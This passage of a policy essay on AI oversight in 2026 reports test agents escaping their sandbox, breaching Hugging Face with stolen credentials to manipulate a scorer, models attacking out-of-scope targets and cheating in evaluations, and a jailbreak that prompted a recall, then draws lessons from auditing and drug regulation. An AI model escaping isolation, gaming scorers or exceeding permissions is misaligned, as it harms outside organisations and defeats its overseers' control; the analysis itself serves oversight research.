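On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had added its stricter filter, which stops the reported technique over 99% of the time but also causes more refusals. Anthropic said that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that describes CAISI's view accurately, the government's own testers thought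 well of the safeguards that had prompted the recall.

Anthropic also agreed to give officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that the company would work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

#### Whether the recall prevented harm

The rule clearly changed Anthropic's behaviour. Without the order, Fable 5 would have stayed online, because the company had already refused to withdraw it. Anthropic would probably also have been slower to block the technique, which it considered routine defensive work.

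The evidence that it reduced harm is much weaker. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have used Opus 4.8, which stayed available and, by Anthropic's account, found the same flaws. Blocking this one technique therefore probably prevented almost no harm.

The best argument for the recall is that officials could not have known this on Friday afternoon. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes a view that a fast, sweeping suspension is the cautious choice because the government can stop access first and examine the technical evidence later. This is reasonable while the evidence is missing, but running the same prompts on other models takes hours or days, not 19 days. CNAS recommends a permanent process in which CAISI and the NSA reproduce a reported jailbreak, try it on other models and match the response to the danger. Under that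 process, the most informative test would have come before the decision instead of after it.

The harms are easier to identify. Businesses in finance, health care and critical infrastructure lost, without notice, tools they had built into their daily work. Defenders with access to Mythos 5 lost it too, although the reported bypass gave them nothing they didn't already have. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that the stricter filter still harms defenders, since most organisations will never qualify for Mythos and now get a weaker model for much of their defensive work. She runs a security company, so she speaks for the users affected.

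### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, to measure the models' maximum hacking ability, so it had reduced their refusals and switched off the filters that protect the public versions. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The prototype, which OpenAI never intended to release, led the effort.

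According to OpenAI (2026), the test environment had no direct internet access, but it could fetch software packages through an internal server. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to get out, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold material about the test. Using stolen credentials and further unknown flaws, they ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and reached its production database. They also got into four accounts on other services with credentials they had found exposed online.

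The sequence below comes from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), and the June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents using an improvised message board to move through its network; on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
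| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | Another internal alert reports unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |

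If staff had stopped the test on 27 June, the July attack would probably not have happened. OpenAI's monitoring tool worked and people were on call to act on its alerts, but they misjudged how serious this one was. The company acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It said it had improved its monitoring and was strengthening the isolation of models under test.

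#### What outside investigators added

OpenAI first said that the agents had broken in to steal the test's solutions. At OpenAI's request, METR and the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research examined transcripts from about 1,300 agents and reached a different conclusion. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on the board, and some 700 joined the attack. By then, the agents could already produce an answer to any task without solving it as intended. Their transcripts show that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make it accept those answers as legitimate.

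Given the corrected explanation, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI thinks its agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on a task that might be impossible. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% were among the hardest 22%. Removing unsolvable tasks or limiting the time allowed might therefore help, though either change would make the test less informative about what a patient attacker could achieve.

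The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose, so it left out the decision of 27 June and the earlier activity, which went back to May. OpenAI also hasn't published the instructions it gave the agents. METR has since called for broader independent investigations into whether particular training encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. Such work could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI*.

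#### Similar incidents elsewhere

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests since April. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

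AISI had the same problem during a routine hacking test that began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents in AISI's test had open internet access, and some safety filters were off. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". According to OpenAI, two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved models from another developer.

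These breaches would not have happened without the tests, but the models would still have had the same abilities. Selected partners already had access to GPT-5.6 Sol before the attack, and a customer or a thief might have been the first to discover how well it could chain flaws together. The test also exposed a serious flaw in Artifactory, a widely used software product, and OpenAI reported it to the maker.

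Tests of this kind work best with safeguards off, but mistakes also do the most damage then, so testers have to isolate the model to make up for the safeguards they remove. Most testing standards are much more specific about what to measure than about how to isolate the model. This gap matters for laws that would make testing compulsory, because more organisations, including government bodies with small staffs, would then run models without safeguards.

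### Does the AI Act cover testing?

The AI Act would be easier to apply to the Hugging Face breach if a released product had caused it, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

The four members of the European Parliament who say that the Act doesn't cover testing, including Brando Benifei, argue that this gap leaves Europeans "unprotected". They also criticize the EU for shelving separate rules that would have made it easier to hold AI companies liable for harm.

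The Commission rejects this interpretation. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission can act "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, including through cyberattacks and biological or chemical misuse, according to an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express.

The lawmakers seem to have the better reading of the text for a model that never leaves the laboratory, such as OpenAI's prototype. The Commission has a stronger argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had started to release in June and the American government had cleared for broad release by 8 July, before the attack peaked. If the model was also on the EU market by then, OpenAI had continuing duties to assess and reduce its risks. The Commission could also argue that an agent attacking a real company's servers is no longer merely being tested. But the exception for real-world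 conditions was written for planned trials, so an accidental escape fits it awkwardly. The breach also happened about three weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, shares the lawmakers' concern about liability. He says the Act requires developers to have dealt with safety risks by the time a model reaches the market, and notes that the recent incidents happened before then. The EU's cybersecurity and data protection laws could also apply, whether or not the attacker was a model under test.

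The outcome matters most for models that developers use only internally. If the lawmakers are right, a company could run a model for months without safeguards, and the EU's main AI law would apply only when the company decided to sell the model.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model. OpenAI had planned to release Astra publicly in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

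No law required OpenAI to run these tests or act on them. Unlike the recall of Fable 5, the decision came before release, so no customer lost a tool they depended on. This is the clearest known case of a developer cancelling a release because of a voluntary test. In earlier cases, such as Claude Opus 4, the developer added safeguards and released the model anyway.

Without the tests, OpenAI would probably have gone ahead in October as planned, though other events in September may also have influenced its decision. On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around restrictions on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools in response. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American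 government websites. A Senate investigation into the Hugging Face breach was already under way, and the Federal Trade Commission was examining several developers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also publicly agreed with Amodei that the industry needed to control its pace.

All of this made a release riskier for the company than it would have been in spring. A model that exceeded its permissions while a customer was using it would have looked much worse after the summer's breaches. The same test result might have led only to a delay or an extra filter in a quieter month.

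OpenAI was under commercial pressure to release the model. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors, as Reuters reported on 29 September. Cancelling a flagship release at that point was expensive, which suggests that OpenAI took the results seriously and wasn't only looking for good publicity.

OpenAI began releasing the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, a few weeks before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The earlier model had also tended to exceed its permissions, which makes it harder to tell how strict OpenAI's standard was. AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In a simulation, the model attacked targets outside the test's scope without being asked to in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain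 attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The tests of the two Astra models may have measured different things, and customers get GPT-6 Astra with its filters on. It isn't clear whether GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse or OpenAI had become more cautious.

Cancelling a release also doesn't prevent harm from a model's use inside the company. OpenAI's July prototype was never meant for customers, and it still reached Hugging Face's database. A model that doesn't reliably stay within its permissions can do the same during internal use, so pausing that use may have prevented more harm than cancelling the launch did. Nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how much harm the pause prevented, because that depends on what the agents would have been doing and how well the company would have monitored them.

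### What three cases can and can't establish

A single case is enough to show that something can happen. In June 2026, a government took a widely used closed model offline within a day. The Hugging Face breach showed that a safety test can harm outsiders, and the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra showed that a bad test result can outweigh commercial pressure. Each case also shows where a mechanism can fail, which helps people who design rules even if that failure is rare.

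One case can't show how often a mechanism works, partly because the cases the public hears about aren't a representative sample. Suppose that ten models fail an internal test in one year, and that their developers cancel one release and go ahead with the other nine. If only the cancellation makes the news, an outsider would see a success rate of 100% when the true rate was 10%. News coverage can also make testing look less effective than it is, because nobody reports on a developer that quietly repairs a model after a failed test and launches it three weeks late.

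Breaches have the same problem. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself and disclosed it before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved. The attack might never have become known if Hugging Face had missed it.

To estimate how often something happens, testers must count every attempt, including the uneventful ones. AISI has done this for cheating in its hacking tests, where cheating means taking an action that is prohibited or outside the test's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). If runs are independent, a tester who runs GPT-5.6 Sol 20 times has about a 93% chance of seeing at least one attempt. Testers should therefore plan for cheating in every evaluation. An equivalent count for releases would list every model that failed an internal test and what its developer did next.

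## Evidence from other regulated industries

Even a complete list of failed tests would not show what developers would have done without a testing requirement. Showing that takes a comparison group, and no study of rules for frontier AI has one. Researchers in other fields have compared factories under different audit systems, or drug deaths in places where switching to another drug was easy and places where it was hard. Some also measured the harm itself, which studies of AI rules rarely do.

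### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on audits comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and sends pollution readings to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as the companies in the White House accord do. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement at about half of 473 factories over two years.

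The old system had strict rules. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification over inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the trial, cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably inventing readings.

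The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned more.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers rechecked a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported only 7% of readings for airborne particles as over the legal limit, while 59% of the engineers' readings were over it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance, and the reform cut such false reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from better firms joining the trial.

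About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the factories with reformed audits. The fall came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the regulator's penalties, which gave the worst polluters the most to lose from an honest report. Factories more than ten times over a limit faced a closure notice or a power cut in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% for those up to one and a half times over.

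The estimate for pollution is less secure than the one for false reports. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11, though the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine. The trial also can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every reformed factory got the whole package. Better auditors also can't help with the roughly three in ten factories that filed no report in a given year under either system.

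The finding about payment applies well to AI, because an auditor who hopes to be hired again has the same reason to please an AI developer as to please a textile mill. Brundage and colleagues propose certifying AI auditors and allowing a supervisor to withdraw the certification. Gujarat already had this kind of certification for its auditors, and it did not prevent false reports by itself.

Rechecking is harder to copy in AI. Another team can rerun an automated test on the same version of a model within hours, but nobody will repeat a $1.9 million laboratory trial to check an auditor. The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that used its powers. In the year before the audit trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories at least once. By early December 2026, neither the EU nor California had announced a fine against a frontier developer under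 its AI rules.

### Volkswagen and the known test

Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its pollution controls just for the day. Volkswagen did the same with software. American regulators tested new cars in a laboratory, on rollers, with a published sequence of speeds. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

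Official tests missed Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions for years. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. They reported in May 2014 that the two Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a repair that didn't solve the problem. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models. In 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US penalties.

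This case shows how a fixed, public test can go wrong, though a single case can't show how often companies cheat. It also supports giving regulators a veto, because the refusal to approve new cars achieved what a year of questioning had not. With AI, test results can mislead even if no engineer is dishonest, because the model may recognise a test and behave differently.

For AI, the equivalent of testing a car on the road would be checking a random sample of a model's real use, or running unannounced tests on the version customers get. Such checks could show whether filters work in practice, but they would reveal less about dangerous abilities that few customers try to use.

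### Methamphetamine ingredients

The best-measured attempts to prevent misuse come from drug policy. In the 1990s, illegal laboratories in the United States made methamphetamine from ephedrine, an ingredient in legal medicines. In 1995 the government shut down two companies that had apparently supplied more than half of the ingredients used to make the drug nationwide. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) measured the effects of the shutdowns.

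| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% |
| Hospital admissions related to amphetamines | Fell 50% |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell 35% |
| Use among people under arrest | Fell 55% |
| Property and violent crime | No evidence of a substantial fall |

This is a before-and-after comparison, but a sudden tripling of the price is hard to explain by anything other than the operation. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests came close to theirs within 18 months. If the fall in hospital admissions shrank steadily from 50% to zero over that time, the operation prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. That is a large benefit from closing two companies, though the government would have had to keep finding new suppliers to close to sustain it.

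Later state laws restricted shop sales of medicines that contain ingredients used to make methamphetamine. The laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36% but had no detectable effect on how much of the drug people used, probably because users could get supplies from other states.

In AI misuse, the nearest counterpart to ephedrine is synthetic DNA, a physical ingredient that most people have to buy from a specialist. The 1995 operation worked at first because two suppliers had so much of the market, but its effect faded as methamphetamine makers found other sources. The new American policy on DNA screening leaves other sources available from the start, because it doesn't apply to suppliers whose customers are all privately funded.

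### OxyContin and heroin

In August 2010 the manufacturer of OxyContin, a prescription painkiller, made its pills difficult to crush or dissolve in order to reduce misuse. People had been crushing the old pills to snort or inject the whole dose at once. Patients could still swallow the new pills as before. The change resembles a filter on an AI model, which is also meant to stop misuse without getting in the way of ordinary users.

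Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, looked for sudden changes in national trends and compared areas where switching to heroin was easier with areas where it was harder. Opioid consumption stopped rising in the month the new pill appeared. Heroin deaths began to climb a month later, and climbed faster in areas where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. For each opioid death that the new pill prevented, one more person died from heroin. Displacement therefore cancelled the whole reduction in deaths, whereas the earlier worked example assumed it would cancel half.

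States where more people had misused OxyContin before 2010 later had larger increases in deaths from fentanyl and other illegal drugs, apparently because illegal markets had grown to serve the new demand. This is evidence against the possibility that the new pill saved lives later by leading fewer people to start misusing opioids.

Complete displacement is probably a worst case for AI. People dependent on opioids had an urgent physical reason to find a substitute, while many people who asked Grok for a picture of a woman in a bikini would not bother to install an image model. Heroin was also at least as deadly as the drug it replaced, whereas someone blocked by a leading AI model often ends up with a weaker one. Organised criminals are more like the opioid users because they depend on their tools, and many already use several AI models. Evans and colleagues' conclusion about drug policy,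 that the benefits are "easily undone when readily available substitutes exist", probably holds for these criminals.

### Customer checks in banking

Banks must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. AI developers' identity checks work on the same principle. The banking rules are several decades old, but there is still no reliable estimate of how much crime they prevent.

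The available figures on anti-money-laundering rules cover the money that authorities recover. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1%, and probably about 0.2%, of the money criminals launder through the financial system. Ronald Pol, a policy researcher, concluded in 2020 that the rules cut criminals' funds by less than 0.1%, and that companies spent over 100 times as much on compliance as governments recovered.

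These figures show that the rules recover little money, but they don't measure how much crime the rules deter. Seizure statistics leave out the fraudster who gives up because he can't open an account, and the extra cost of hiring a professional launderer. An AI safeguard that stopped every attack would look just as ineffective if researchers counted only the criminals it helped to catch.

There is better evidence on how carefully businesses carry out such checks. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and sent more than 7,000 emails to firms around the world that set up companies for clients. They varied the wording at random. In nearly half of the replies, firms did not ask for the identification that international standards require. Mentioning the standards made no difference, and offering extra money for secrecy made firms less likely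 to ask.

AI developers face a similar temptation, because they lose revenue with each customer they turn away. With their consent, an outside body could test them in the same way, by applying for restricted models under invented identities and publishing how many applications succeeded. This would measure how well developers apply their rules, but not how much crime the rules prevent.

### What made the difference

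Each success depended on conditions that frontier AI meets only in part.

| Condition | Evidence | Closed AI models | Open-weight AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company chooses, pays and rechecks the auditor | False reports fell 80% in Gujarat | Mostly absent, since developers hire their own auditors | Anyone can test the model, but only after release |
| The test resembles normal use | Volkswagen's cars recognised the test | Doubtful, since models can recognise tests | Equally doubtful |
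| A bad result has consequences | Gujarat's worst polluters cleaned up the most | The EU can fine developers or withdraw models but has not yet done so | No one can recall a released model |
| A few suppliers control the market | Closing two suppliers tripled the price of methamphetamine | True of the most capable models | Many developers in several countries |
| People have no close substitute | Heroin replaced OxyContin | True of the newest abilities, for a few months | These models are often the substitute |

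The newest closed models have no close substitute until open-weight models catch up, which AISI estimated in 2026 takes four to seven months for hacking. Methamphetamine prices took about as long to recover after the ephedrine suppliers were closed, but that was a single shock. Each new closed model with good safeguards starts another delay, so attackers who rely on open-weight models would stay several months behind for as long as the gap lasted.

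The practical delay may be longer than AISI's estimate, which compares what models can do, because large open-weight models need expensive hardware. Tighter control of closed models might also slow open-weight models if open-weight developers make progress partly by training on closed models' answers, as Anthropic says Alibaba did.

But the delay provides no benefit for abilities that open-weight models already have, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email. The estimate also covers only hacking, so the gap in biology could be quite different.

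### RAND's models for AI security

These comparisons assume that closed models stay closed, but anyone who stole a model's parameters could use it without any safeguards. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) asked how governments could make developers protect their models. They examined seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records and payment cards, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

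They concluded that a regime needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, independent checks and a means of enforcement. Several regimes had weaknesses in one of these:

- The health department at first relied mostly on health care organisations' own assessments of how well they protected patient records. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread failures.
- Defence contractors could certify their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found missing basics, such as a second login step. Many now need an outside assessment to win contracts.
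- Some of the scanning tools that check payment-card security missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.
- Approval of cloud services for government use was so slow that some agencies used unapproved services.

The first two examples support the finding from Gujarat that companies' own reports are a poor guide to compliance. In the cloud example, a testing rule caused displacement, and a compulsory AI review with too few testers could do the same.

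Mitch and colleagues then describe four options for AI.

| Option | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces on all developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Approval that developers need before federal agencies can use their models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
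| Self-regulation, with government advice and shared intelligence | Low | Low | Low |

Under the first option, the strictest tier would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California uses. Government hackers would try to break into developers' systems, and developers would report serious security incidents within 72 hours. A developer that failed a check would first get a deadline to fix the problem, perhaps 30 days for a critical one. Fines or a halt to training could follow, though fines might be capped at about 2% of annual revenue.

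The RAND researchers say that government enforcement may be justified if policymakers believe AI could cause a catastrophe, and that lighter arrangements may be enough if they see less risk. The White House accord is closest to the last two options, since it adds outside auditors to self-regulation but has no body that could withdraw a company's certificate.

The ratings in the table are the researchers' judgements. They had too little public data on security under the seven regimes to say which one worked best, and they interviewed few current employees of AI companies. Their study is therefore more useful for designing a regime than for predicting how much harm it would prevent.

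### Whether AI is too different

AI may differ too much from factories, cars and drugs for these results to apply. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no long record of security failures causing widespread harm and that its technical standards are immature. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold in other sectors.

The objection that these results may not carry over to AI is convincing where they depended on measurement. Gujarat's engineers could compare a pollution reading with a legal limit, but there is no agreed limit on how much a model may help a novice biologist. Pollution standards also stay relevant for years, while a test of an AI model may be out of date within months.

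The findings about people are more likely to apply to frontier AI, because auditors want to keep their clients and criminals look for substitutes whatever the product. Regulators of frontier AI also have the advantage of supervising few developers. By contrast, the American rules on health records cover more than a million organisations, and the office that enforces them had only 60 investigators at one point.

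A regulator could also test the objection by repeating the Gujarat trial with AI developers. There are too few developers to split into two groups, but the regulator could randomise by release. For each new model, a coin toss would decide whether the developer chose the auditor or the regulator assigned and paid one, and a second team would rerun some of the tests in both groups. Ten developers with four releases a year would provide 80 audits in two years. If false passes fell as much as in Gujarat, from 29% to about 6%, the trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The real chance would be somewhat lower, because audits of the same developer are not independent.
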